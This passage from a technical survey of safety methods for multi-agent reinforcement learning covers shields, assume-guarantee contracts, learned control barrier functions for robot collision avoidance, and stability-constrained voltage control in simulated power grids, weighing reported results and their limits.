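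Melcer and colleagues report that agents with their local shields stayed safe in every test and performed about as well as agents with central shields. In a poster, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions on the grid tasks, compared with thousands during training without shields. The method starts from a central shield, so it can't be used where that shield is too large to compute.

It also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. The same researchers relaxed this requirement in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how limited sight affects shielded robots. Their shields track all the states the team could be in, given what one agent has observed. They placed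 two robots that moved at random on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 73% of runs ended in a collision. With the less restrictive of two shields, there were no collisions, and the robots reached their targets in 93% of runs when they could see two cells away. When they could see no surrounding cells, this fell to 30%, and in 33% of runs the shield reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe, although a real robot would still have to do something. With three robots that could see one cell away, the shield reached such a point in 41% of runs.

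### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute local shields directly, without a central one. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield enforces a guarantee and may rely on guarantees that other shields enforce. They put the agents in an order, and each agent's shield may rely only on the guarantees of agents before it.

The main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random and the other nine have learned controllers. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Once a second it changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and in the model a damaged car comes to a standstill and can no longer control the gap in front. So most of the cars can't have a local shield unless it can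 assume that the car behind will keep its distance. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield doesn't need this assumption. That shield guarantees that the rear car keeps its distance, which the next car's shield can then assume, and so on up the line.

The method saves a great deal of computation. With only two controlled cars, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full problem, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and copied it to all nine cars.

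The researchers measured performance by adding up the gaps between cars, so a lower score is better and means the cars drive closer together. The shielded cars scored 26,435, an average gap of roughly 29 metres, without any safety violations. The best policy trained without a shield scored 16,854, an average gap of roughly 19 metres, but its cars drove close enough to risk a crash. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, the shielded agents performed better than the best unshielded ones, scoring 172 compared with 291.

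Engineers have to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as an art. For some tasks, the guarantees also have no suitable order. If two robots carry a long panel that neither can hold alone, each robot's guarantee that it will keep its end up depends on the other's, so neither guarantee can come first.

### Mutual promises certified together

Adalat and colleagues allow such circular promises. A contract in their system is a list of promises (φ₁, …, φₙ) written in temporal logic, one for each agent. Each agent's shield enforces that agent's promise, and each agent may rely on all the others' promises.

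Circular reasoning can easily go wrong. Suppose car 1's shield allows "go" on the assumption that car 2 waits, while car 2's shield allows "go" on the assumption that car 1 waits. Each shield is correct if its assumption holds, but both cars go and they collide. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by certifying the whole contract at once. They first check that the promises together imply the safety property. They then combine the model of the environment with one automaton per promise and search for a fixed point, a set of states that no longer changes when the program repeats the following test:

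- Start with all states of the combined model.
- Remove a state if any promise is already broken there.
- Also remove it if there is no way to give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads only to states still in the set.
- Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The contract is certified if the starting state is still in the set. The set is then an invariant, because the team starts inside it and no allowed combination of actions leads out. The circularity is harmless because the program has checked the agents' lists together, without assuming that any promise holds. The faulty pair of shields at the junction would fail this check because their lists allow (1,1).

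With the promise "car 2 always waits", the program can certify the lists {wait, go} for car 1 and {wait} for car 2, so car 1 can go. But car 2 can never cross while this promise holds. The logic can also express "car 2 waits until car 1 has crossed", but the researchers did not include such promises in their experiments.

The program builds a library of certified contracts before training. During training, a selection rule tries different contracts and increasingly favours those under which the team gets more reward. Every contract in the library is safe, and the rule switches contracts only between episodes, so the search for higher rewards can't weaken the safety guarantee.

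The experiments covered 6 simulated environments with 2 or 3 learning agents each, and compared 15 variants of learning algorithms with and without shields.

| Environment | Safety property | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | agents keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | no train becomes deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 |
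| Level-Based Foraging | no agent fails when it tries to load food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner always has a way back until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | no empty robot blocks one carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

In Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, no set of local shields could enforce the property without promises between agents. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner's shield must allow for the others leaving their plates, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. The runner can pass if the other two promise, under a contract, to stay on their plates.

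Certified contracts rule out violations by construction, so the paper mainly compares reward, using learning curves averaged over three runs. Where ordinary local shields existed, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with those shields and approached the reward of a shielded team under central control. Excluding the time needed to build the library, training took about as long with contracts as with ordinary shields. In the four environments where both were tested, training with one learning algorithm took 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields.

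Only Car Platoon has a property about physical collisions. The others mostly concern blocked routes and failed tasks, so they test coordination well but provide less evidence about preventing injury or damage.

### How large the solved problems are

Koenighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle models with billions of states. A few agents can reach that size, because the number of joint states is the product of each agent's number of states. If one car has a thousand possible states, three such cars together have a billion.

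| Type of shield | Largest team tested | Do agents communicate while running? |
|---|---|---|
| Central (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | 2 robots | yes |
| Factored (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | 4 agents | yes |
| Local, with limited sight (Yang and Yoshida) | 3 robots | no |
| Promises in a fixed order (Brorholt and colleagues) | 9 cars or 10 tanks | no |
| Mutual promises (Adalat and colleagues) | 3 agents | no |

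Brorholt and colleagues handle larger teams than Adalat and colleagues, who search the combined states of the whole team, because they compute each shield from only what one agent observes. The car platoon in Adalat and colleagues' version has two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20.

Engineers can handle larger systems if they accept weaker evidence. Wete, Greenyer and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production*, simulated a factory cell in which four robots weld a car underbody. A central program lists the permitted task assignments, excluding any that could cause a collision, and a learned policy chooses among them. The researchers tested versions with up to 10 robots and 40 tasks. At this size, they used 113 random simulations, rather than a check of every state, to test whether the robots would complete their work cycle with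 a probability of at least 0.98. They found no safety violations in 2,000 simulated cycles of the four-robot cell.

### What the guarantee assumes

The model must be finite and must include everything that can happen. In the car platoon model, for instance, no car can brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. Real cars can brake several times harder, so a shield computed from this model could allow gaps that are too short. Wete and colleagues also warn that models go out of date when the requirements of a production line change. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose learning the shield when no model or safety specification is available, but then someone has to establish that the learned shield is correct.

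A shield also needs correct sensing. It looks up the allowed actions for the system's estimated state, so if that estimate omits a pedestrian, it will use the wrong list. Adalat and colleagues require each agent to be able to determine its allowed actions from the current contract and its own observations.

Every agent must also run its shield at all times and use the same contract as the others. Suppose two cars switch from a contract in which car 2 waits to one in which car 1 waits. If car 2 switches first, both cars may briefly have permission to go. Adalat and colleagues rule this out in their proof by allowing contract changes only when an episode ends and the environment resets. Traffic never resets, so a real fleet would need another safe way to switch.

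### Road users who have made no promise

Human drivers and cars from other makers don't run these shields. If car 1's shield relies on a contract that car 2 always waits, it will still let car 1 go when the crossing car is outside the scheme. The guarantee no longer applies in that case, and the other car may also go, causing a collision that the strict check would have prevented. Contracts therefore let traffic flow better but give up some protection against cars outside the scheme.

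The cautious solution is to treat the stranger as part of the environment and prepare for anything it might do. Brorholt and colleagues do this with the front car of their platoon, so the cars behind it stay safe however it drives within the model's limits. This doesn't work for a stranger in the middle of the line, because the car ahead could no longer assume that the stranger will keep its distance, and without that assumption it has no shield. At the junction, car 1 would have to wait whenever the other car could arrive in time to hit it.

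A less cautious shield can accept a small risk. Koenighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if, after it, the agent can still keep the probability of harm within a set number of steps below a limit. Their example is a drone that can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that behaves very irregularly. But such a shield considers only future risk, so it may allow a slightly risky action at every step because the agent could still behave safely afterwards. The total risk can then exceed the limit. The shield also needs these probabilities as input, so for human drivers the guarantee would depend on data about how people drive.

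Car makers could also agree on a shared contract. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, show how one agent can replace another that meets the same contract without changing the rest of the team. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit and a required probability of success. In three simulated benchmarks, with five training runs each, the teams completed their tasks in every final evaluation. But the contracts concern finishing a task, and the method assumes that idle agents don't get in the way. In one test environment, agents can share a cell. A contract between car makers would also have to require cars to keep apart, and each maker would need evidence that the others' cars do so.

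## Learned barrier functions for collision avoidance

The shields described so far rely on finite models, in which robots occupy cells and choose from a short list of moves. Drones and cars move continuously, so control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a number h(x), calculated from the state x, that measures the remaining safety margin. The safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and the controller must always satisfy

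dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but no faster than αh, so the system must use it up more slowly as less remains. At the fastest permitted rate, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never becomes negative.

Usually, a nominal controller proposes a command that suits the task, such as driving straight to the goal. A filter then finds the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition, much as a post-shield replaces an unsafe action.

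### Two robots on a line

Two robots drive towards each other along a line and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. Let α be 1 per second. The margin shrinks at the closing speed, so the condition becomes:

closing speed (in m/s) ≤ d − 0.5

When the robots are 2 m apart, they may approach each other at up to 1.5 m/s. The closing speed depends on both robots, so an engineer has to divide the limit between them. With equal shares, each may drive at up to 0.75 m/s. If both drive at their limits, which fall as the gap narrows, they are 1.05 m apart after one second, and each may then drive at only 0.28 m/s.

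If one robot drives at 1.2 m/s while the other keeps to its 0.75 m/s share, they close at 1.95 m/s, which breaks the condition. The second robot could still avoid a collision by slowing to 0.3 m/s and later backing away, but only if it detects the other's speed and has room behind it. If it keeps taking half the permitted closing speed, the robots are less than 0.5 m apart after about one second.

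The example assumes that robots can change speed instantly. If they can only brake at 1 m/s² each, d − 0.5 is not a valid barrier function. For example, robots that are 0.6 m apart and closing at 1 m/s still have a positive margin, but they need 0.25 m to stop and have only 0.1 m. A valid function has to include speed. If each robot can brake at a, they need a distance of v²/(4a) to stop from a closing speed of v, so a better choice is:

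h = √(4a(d − 0.5)) − v

A barrier function for collision avoidance can be a formula whose value is negative whenever two robots can no longer stop in time. Engineers can derive such formulas for a pair of simple robots. This is much harder for vehicles with complicated motion, or for a robot with several neighbours, since there may be no single command that satisfies the conditions for all the pairs at once.

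### One function for any number of robots

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to act as the barrier function. The network treats the team as a graph that connects each robot to the other robots within its sensing radius R and to the points where its laser scanner detects obstacles. Each connection carries the relative position and, where it matters, the relative velocity. The network weights this information by importance, adds it up and returns one margin hᵢ for robot i. A second network with the same structure returns the robot's command.

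Their theorem states that robots never collide, whatever their number, if they start with every hᵢ ≥ 0 and three conditions hold:

- A neighbour at distance R has no effect on hᵢ, so the margin does not jump when a neighbour comes into range or leaves.
- No robot is in a collision in any state where every hᵢ ≥ 0.
- The robots' commands keep dhᵢ/dt + αhᵢ ≥ 0 for every robot.

The proof divides time into periods in which no robot's set of neighbours changes. Within a period, no margin can fall below zero, for the same reason as in the two-robot example. When the neighbours change, the margins stay continuous, so every robot begins the next period with hᵢ ≥ 0. The proof holds for teams of any size because each condition involves only one robot and a limited number of neighbours.

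However, dhᵢ/dt depends on both the robot's own commands and its neighbours'. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot can rely on the condition without exchanging commands only if the others follow the same policy. The guarantee therefore covers only fleets in which every robot follows that policy, and a robot from another maker could break it, like the robot that drove at 1.2 m/s.

### How the barrier and the controller learn together

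Training uses a simulated group of 8 robots with 8 obstacles. The learning program does not use rewards, so this is joint training but not reinforcement learning. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current controller and record the states that the robots reach.
2. Label a robot's state unsafe if it is in a collision, and safe if it avoids collisions for the next T steps. Leave other states unlabelled, since a robot that has not yet crashed may already be going too fast to stop.
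3. Adjust the barrier network so that h is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and adjust both networks to reduce violations of the barrier condition.
4. Use the current barrier to calculate the safe commands closest to the nominal ones for the whole team, and train the controller to imitate them.

In four of the five types of simulated vehicle, T was 32 steps, or about one second. The calculation in step 4 needs the state of the whole team, but the trained controller needs only local observations and takes up 1.5 megabytes on each robot. The deployed system has no shield, or separate filter that checks commands, so its safety depends on how well the controller has learned.

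### Simulations with up to 1,024 robots

Zhang and colleagues tested teams of 8 to 1,024 robots in spaces of fixed size, so larger teams were also more crowded. Their safety rate, the share of robots that never collide during a run, was over 80% with more than 1,000 robots. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would collide at least once.

Results were better in less crowded spaces. With 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision. Those tests used vehicles with simple, linear equations of motion, and the two-dimensional version had one robot per unit of floor area, compared with 16 in the most crowded tests without obstacles. For vehicles with more complicated motion, the researchers report a success rate of over 55%, compared with less than 10% for their earlier method.

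They also compared the learned controller with barriers designed by hand. A central filter that computed all commands together became too slow beyond 32 robots. Local filters, which split each pair's condition as in the two-robot example, had a safety rate similar to the learned controller's when α was 0.1, but many robots did not reach their goals. When α was 1, the filters often required more braking or steering than the vehicles could deliver, and safety fell. In complex environments with up to 256 robots, the learned controller outperformed the best hand-designed barrier by up to 20%.

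A hand-designed barrier that included braking limits, like the square-root formula above, had a safety rate close to 100% for the one type of vehicle it suits. Its robots brake as hard as they can whenever no command satisfies all the conditions, so fewer of them reached their destinations. If safety were the only aim, this simpler method would be hard to improve on for such vehicles.

The main comparison with MARL used InforMARL, which rewards robots for reaching their goals and penalises collisions. With 1,024 robots, the learned barrier method, GCBF+, outperformed InforMARL by up to 40% in complex environments. But almost all the InforMARL robots reached their goals at every team size, while the share that did so under GCBF+ fell as the space became more crowded. The paper's claim that GCBF+ avoids a trade-off between safety and performance is therefore too strong, because the method removes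 the trade-off from the training formula but not from crowded spaces.

### Flights with up to eight drones

The researchers also flew Crazyflie drones, which weigh about 30 grams. In the main test, the drones started in a circle and each had to swap places with the drone opposite. The largest group tested had eight drones. Six drones made the swap 32 times without a collision, and six also completed all eight trials with large fixed obstacles between them. In other flights, a person moved an obstacle around unpredictably, and four drones landed on moving ground robots.

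These flights show that the controller can cope with real motors and air currents, which its simple training model left out. They didn't test decentralised operation on separate devices, because a laptop ran the controller for all the drones 50 times a second and sent them commands by radio. A tracking system with base stations around the flight area provided positions, and the laptop simulated the laser readings because the drones carried no laser scanners. Thirty-two successful trials also can't rule out a collision rate of several per cent.

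### Checking whether a learned barrier is valid

The theorem applies only to a function that meets its conditions in every state. Training reduces violations only in the states the program samples, so the trained network is a candidate barrier function, not a proven one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe formal verification of their networks as difficult, if not impossible.

The collisions in their simulations are consistent with the theorem. The network may have violated the barrier condition in states not covered in training, or some of the random starting positions may have been outside the set where every hᵢ ≥ 0. The theorem also assumes continuous control, but the simulated robots updated their commands every 0.03 seconds. The researchers suspect this difference caused the few collisions under the hand-made barrier with braking limits.

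*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checks a learned barrier for a single system. The safe set must exclude every state the engineer has declared unsafe, which is fairly easy to arrange by shrinking the set. It is harder to show that, at every point on the set's boundary, at least one permitted command keeps the system from leaving. Their program covers the boundary with small boxes. For each box, it bounds how h changes with the state and how the system can move, then combines these bounds to find the worst possible dh/dt under the best command. This extends the bound propagation described earlier to the network's slopes.

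The barrier is valid if the worst case is acceptable in every box; otherwise the result is inconclusive. Hu and colleagues report a verified rate 20% higher than that of earlier methods, in less total time. Later work improves the bounds further. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, by Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, verifies larger networks by replacing computationally intensive exact checks with linear bounds and refining the boxes where necessary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tighten the bounds for networks with smooth activations in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, but still describe verification as challenging.

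These checks do not transfer easily to GCBF+. Hu and colleagues show that a safe command exists, which is enough if a filter then selects it. GCBF+ has no such filter when deployed, so an engineer would also have to prove that the learned controller always chooses a safe command. Each robot's margin also depends on its neighbours' commands, which depend on their own neighbours, so a proof for one robot must cover the possible arrangements of a much larger group.

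Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) address verification for whole teams in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. Each agent has its own barrier function, and the condition on its margin also depends on its neighbours' margins. A second function for each agent measures its progress towards the goal. After initial training, a verifier searches for states that violate the conditions, and the learning program uses these counterexamples to improve the networks. To avoid repeating this process for a large team, the researchers reuse controllers and certificates from a smaller team with matching local structure. They report certifying that simulated robot teams and vehicle platoons stay safe and reach their goals. The proof holds only if errors in the model of motion stay within the allowance it makes for them.

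### Learning without equations of motion

GCBF+ needs equations for how the robots move and a nominal controller that can reach the goals. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements with a MARL method called DGPPO. It learns from simulated runs without access to the equations behind them.

The method builds its barrier function from the smallest gap that will occur between robots if they follow a given policy from the current state. Suppose that gap is 0.7 m. One step later, the smallest future gap is still at least 0.7 m, because the earlier minimum already covered every later moment. The smallest future gap therefore never decreases while the robots follow the policy, which makes it a valid barrier function for that policy. A network learns to predict this value from local observations. When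 the policy satisfies the barrier condition, training improves task performance; otherwise, training reduces the violation.

DGPPO's safety rates were close to 100% on seven simulated tasks with three agents, and on one of those tasks with five and seven agents, using the same training settings throughout. The baseline MARL methods tended to favour either safety or performance, depending on their settings. In one task, replacing the learned barrier with a simple hand-made one lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

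The guarantee again requires the condition to hold in every state, which the DGPPO researchers say is hard to achieve through learning. The worst-moment argument also relies on exact values, but the network only estimates them. The method does not cover random disturbances, and it was tested on far smaller teams than GCBF+.

### Late messages

Robots that receive each other's positions by radio act on old information. Suppose the two robots on the line receive a reading of 2 m that is half a second old, and they have been closing at 1.5 m/s since it was taken. The true gap is now 1.25 m. The rule allows them to close at only 0.75 m/s at that distance, but they still close at the 1.5 m/s allowed at 2 m. If all later readings are also half a second old, the gap falls below 0.5 m about 0.9 seconds later and shrinks to about 0.44 m before the robots back away, even though both apply the rule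 correctly to the readings they have.

In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2024) studied this problem with simulated robots that run copies of one learned controller. They trained the controller with 10 robots and counted a test run as safe only if no robot collided, which is a stricter measure than the safety rate in GCBF+. When messages arrived instantly, robots that could change velocity directly had no collisions, even at twice the training density. For car-like robots, more than 80% of runs were safe.

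Safety fell considerably when messages arrived late. The researchers then added a network that predicts each neighbour's current position from the state, previous command and sending time in its last message. This recovered much of the lost safety. In their model, delays grow with the number of robots in radio range, so crowded robots are closer together and have less current information about each other. With the shortest delays, the controller could still handle twice the density it was trained on, but with longer delays its safety declined.

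The robots also tended to stop short of their goals, because the safety correction rarely fell to exactly zero. When Ballotta and Talak switched the correction off in states that the learned barrier rated as safe, nearly all the robots reached their goals, but more runs ended in collisions. The researchers did not verify the barrier, and they say verification would be crucial in safety-critical uses.

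### Robots that never collide and never arrive

If each robot on the line has its goal behind the other, both slow down as they approach and come almost to a standstill just over 0.5 m apart. They always satisfy the barrier condition but never reach their goals. This is a deadlock, a failure of liveness rather than safety. A single robot can also deadlock if it heads straight for a goal behind a wall, since the filter removes the motion towards the wall and may leave the robot with no motion at all.

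Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer robots reached their goals in crowded simulations partly because of deadlock. Their nominal controller cannot plan a detour, and the learned controller changes the nominal controller's commands as little as possible. Robots trained with InforMARL are rewarded for arriving, so they can learn to move away from the goal temporarily, but they collide more often.

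In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues replace the nominal controller with a learned estimate of the total future cost of reaching the goal. The command combines a push towards lower cost with a push away from danger. The second push is zero when the first already satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise just strong enough to satisfy it. In three small examples with four robots and four obstacles, GCBF+ produced two deadlocks and a collision, while all the robots arrived safely under the new method. The new method also had higher success rates than GCBF+ with 256 and 1,024 simulated robots, especially among many obstacles. Eight Crazyflies swapped places around obstacles with inward corners, where robots easily get stuck, though a central computer again ran the controller. A theorem guarantees safety and arrival if the barrier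 is valid and the future cost is exact, but the trained networks only approximate these.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, start from a policy trained with ordinary MARL and add a learned safety correction. They tested it on a simulated task in which agents spread out over landmarks:

| Method | Violation rate | Arrival rate |
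|---|---|---|
| MARL without safety constraints | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MARL with an adaptive penalty | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MARL with a learned barrier correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MARL with constrained policy updates | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The correction prevented most violations and only slightly reduced arrivals. But these results contradict the abstract, which states that the method consistently achieves zero violations. The paper also defines the violation rate as one minus the arrival rate, which does not match the figures, so it is unclear what the rate measures. Deng and colleagues warn that frequent corrections could still cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

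When two robots meet in a passage too narrow for both, one must back out, and a barrier function does not determine which. A priority rule or a planner above the controllers could do so. Zhang and colleagues are investigating such a planner for GCBF+, but the planner would also need checking.

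## Simulated power grids: voltage control by learned agents

Every inverter affects the voltage all along a power line, so local rules that work well separately can make the voltage swing when they act together. Researchers can prove that some learned rules will not do this. Other methods either only make violations rarer or add a component that needs every agent's proposed action. The evidence for all these methods comes from simulation.

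### Why the voltage rises and falls

*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* by Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) uses a common linear approximation for the voltage along a stretch of line:

v₂ = v₁ − 2(rP + xQ)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the squared voltages at the line's two ends, r and x are its resistance and reactance, and P and Q are the active and reactive power flowing from the first end to the second. All quantities are fractions of a nominal value.

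Suppose v₁ is 1 and both r and x are 0.1. In the evening, charging cars draw 0.6 units of active power, so v₂ is 0.88 and the voltage is √0.88, or about 0.94, which is below the usual lower limit of 0.95. At midday, solar panels send 0.6 units back towards the substation, so P is −0.6, v₂ is 1.12 and the voltage is about 1.06, above the upper limit of 1.05. An inverter at the far end can correct both problems. Injecting 0.12 units of reactive power in the evening raises the voltage to 0.951, and absorbing the same amount at midday lowers it to 1.047.

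For a whole network, the equations combine into

v = Xq + vᵉⁿᵛ

where q lists the reactive power from every inverter and vᵉⁿᵛ lists the squared voltages that the loads and solar panels would produce without it. The matrix X gives the effect of each inverter on each bus, or connection point. The effect is proportional to the reactance of the lines that the two locations share on their routes from the substation. Two inverters at the end of the same long cable therefore affect each other strongly.

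### Two inverters that are stable only apart

Suppose an inverter measures the voltage once a second and adjusts its reactive power to correct 1.2 times the difference from the target. If this error is e, the next error is e − 1.2e = −0.2e. The inverter overshoots slightly, but the error shrinks quickly, from 0.02 to −0.004 and then to 0.0008.

Now suppose an identical inverter joins the same bus. Each measures the same error e and corrects by 1.2e, so the next error is e − 2.4e = −1.4e. An error of 0.02 becomes −0.028, then 0.039, then −0.055, which puts the voltage outside the permitted band around the target of 1. The swings keep growing until the inverters reach the limits of their capacity.

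Neither inverter is faulty, and the failure doesn't depend on learning. Ordinary droop control can also become unstable if engineers choose its settings badly, as Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*. If n identical inverters each correct k times the error, they multiply it by 1 − nk, so it dies out only if nk is between 0 and 2. One inverter can correct almost twice the error, but two must each correct less than the full error, and ten must each correct less than a fifth of it. A test of one inverter can't show that its setting is safe unless the engineer knows how many others will respond to the same voltage.

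### Local rules with a joint guarantee

Shi and colleagues found a condition on the local rules that guarantees joint stability, and Feng and colleagues extended it to inverters that act at intervals. Each controller observes only the voltage at its own bus and returns u, the rate at which its reactive power should change. It does nothing while the voltage is within the permitted band. Outside the band, the slopes of the rules must satisfy

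−(2/ΔT) X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0

where ΔT is the time between actions and ≺ is the matrix version of "less than".

The right-hand half requires each controller to reduce its reactive power faster when its voltage is higher. An engineer can check this for each controller separately. The left-hand half limits how steep the rules can be together, and it depends on the whole network through X. For identical inverters on one bus, it reduces to nk < 2.

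In the original version by Shi and colleagues, the controllers act continuously, so the left-hand half of the condition disappears and any decreasing rule is stable, however steep. The two inverters in the example would be stable under that theorem. They swing because each waits a second between corrections. If both acted twice as often but made the same total correction per second, each would correct 0.6 times the error per step. Together they would multiply the error by −0.2, and the swings would die out. Feng and colleagues argue that real inverters act thousands of times a second, so they usually satisfy the steepness limit. On their 13-bus network, acting more than 0.82 times a second was enough. But the model assumes that each new measurement already reflects every inverter's latest action, so fast control based on late measurements could still be unstable.

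The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until the system settles. In the single-bus example, this can be the square of the next voltage change. If the inverters together correct K times the error e, the next change has size Ke and the one after it K(1 − K)e, ignoring signs. Each step therefore multiplies the square by (1 − K)², so it falls if K is between 0 and 2. For a network, Feng and colleagues use the voltage changes at all the buses, weighted by X⁻¹.

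An engineer can also give every controller the same steepness limit, 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of X and measures the inverters' greatest combined effect. For two inverters on one bus, λ is twice its value for one, so the limit halves. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) optimises the limits to give the learning program more freedom. The average cost was about 5% lower than with the uniform limit and about 18% lower than with the best linear rule.

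Feng and colleagues build the right-hand half of the condition into each controller's network, so it holds during training too. The network's units switch on one after another as the voltage moves further outside the band. Each unit adds its weight to the slope, and the running total must stay positive, so the correction always grows with the error. The researchers check the full condition for the trained controllers.

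The controllers trained together in one simulation, each learning from data at its own bus. The researchers then tested them in 500 scenarios per network, with voltages starting 5% to 15% from nominal. They compared the controllers with a linear rule, whose slope they had also tuned by reinforcement learning, and with an ordinary learning method with no stability condition.

| Test network | Linear rule: steps to recover | Learned, with stability condition: steps to recover | Learned, without condition: steps to recover | Learned, without condition: scenarios not stabilised |
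|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

The controllers with the stability condition brought the voltage back into the band in every scenario. The single-phase 13-bus network had 3 of these controllers, and each 123-bus network had 14. When the unconstrained controllers succeeded, they were often faster. On the three-phase 13-bus network, for example, they took 5.4 steps on average, compared with 14.6 for the constrained ones. This comparison favours the unconstrained controllers because it leaves out the scenarios they failed, which may have been harder. But the condition does restrict what the controllers can learn.

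The guarantee could hold for controllers from different makers without joint training, as long as each control rule is decreasing and no steeper than a shared limit. That limit would need to change as more inverters joined the line.

The proof also relies on a simplified linear grid model that ignores power losses in the lines, although the tests used the full nonlinear equations. It assumes that loads and solar output stay constant while the voltage settles. The theorem requires a controller's response to grow without limit as the voltage error grows, but a real inverter has little spare capacity when strong sun pushes the voltage up. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only buses with controllers. The guarantee is that the voltage eventually recovers, with no limit on how long it stays outside the band or how far it strays, so the proof does not establish the safety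 property that the voltage never leaves the band.

### Penalties and multipliers

Most learned voltage controllers have no built-in stability condition. A simple alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the size of the penalty is as hard to choose here as it was in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' robot tests. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes a single central agent that instead adjusts the penalty during training on a 13-bus network.

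It does so with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is unrelated to the eigenvalue above. The learning program maximises the reward minus λ times the cost of violations, and regularly updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − C₀))

Here C is the observed cost of violations, C₀ is the permitted cost and η sets how fast the penalty adjusts. The penalty rises while C exceeds C₀ and falls when C drops below it.

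Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a team in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*. Four charging stations with ten chargers each share a simulated 33-bus network. Their controllers train together with central critics. In service, each station chooses its charging power from its own data and from voltages and loads at nearby buses. The researchers compared the method, TL-MAPPO, with three standard MARL methods over 100 simulated days:

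| Method | Average voltage violation per five-minute step | Unmet demand per car (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| MASAC | 0.0093 | 1.12 |
| MATD3 | 0.0078 | 0.88 |
| MAPPO | 0.0061 | 0.76 |
| TL-MAPPO | 0.0042 | 0.58 |

The paper reports a reduction in violations of about 45%, which matches the average of the three baselines. Compared with MAPPO, the best of them, the reduction is 31%. TL-MAPPO also adds a transformer, a type of neural network, to process recent observations. The paper does not test the two additions separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the multiplier.

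Violations remain because the multiplier limits their average size over time and acts only during training. The same average can come from a small violation that lasts all day or from one twelve times as large that lasts two hours. The larger one is more likely to damage equipment or trip protective devices.

Agents can also use a multiplier during operation. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) simulates up to 1,000 agents that must keep their total electricity demand within the grid's capacity. Neighbouring agents exchange multipliers until they roughly agree on a value, which works like a shared price for using capacity. With this exchange, the agents met both the limit and their demand, at costs within 0.2% of those under central coordination, whereas agents that did not exchange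 multipliers met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely.

This method scales well because it assumes that no agent's action changes another agent's state. This assumption may suit a cap on total demand, but not inverters that observe and change one another's voltages. The limit also applies only to the long-run average. For agents that affect each other and must meet a limit at every step, the earlier methods that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list had handled at most 20.

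### Correcting the joint action

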